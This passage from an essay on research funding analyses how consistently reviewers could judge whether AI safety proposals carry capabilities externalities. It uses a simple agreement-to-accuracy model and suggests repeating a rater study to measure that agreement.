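Baig and colleagues asked the raters to judge the quality of proposals as if they were mentors choosing four-month projects, and the scoring instructions didn't mention effects on general capabilities. But some of the reasons the raters disagreed would probably affect a capabilities screen too. In 17% of disagreements, one rater had misread the proposal, which careful reading can fix. In another 23%, the raters had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, and anyone predicting a capabilities externality has to make the same kind of forecast.

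A further 21% of disagreements arose because researchers weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently. Reviewers screening for externalities would also have to weigh safety against acceleration, and Hendrycks and Christiano discussed this at length without agreeing on how to do it.

Using several reviewers would help if each does better than chance. Suppose every reviewer has the same probability, p, of correctly judging whether a project should pass, and their mistakes are independent. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

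**agreement = p² + (1 − p)²**

If two reviewers agree 53% of the time, each is right about 62% of the time, and a majority vote of three is right about 68% of the time. If they agree 68% of the time, each is right 80% of the time and the majority about 90%. A panel gains much less if its members share a mistaken belief. For example, most researchers Christiano talked to about RLHF in its early days thought it was impractical, so a larger panel might just have been more confident that companies wouldn't want it.

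A funder could measure agreement about externalities directly by repeating Baig and colleagues' study with a different question. They scheduled about 90 researcher-hours of rating and discussion, so repeating it would cost little compared with a $20 million grant programme. Reviewers could apply NSF's wording, the x-risk sheet and a rough numerical estimate to the same proposals. The funder would still have to check that the most consistent rule was a good one, since reviewers applying NSF's wording could agree perfectly and still approve every project like InstructGPT.
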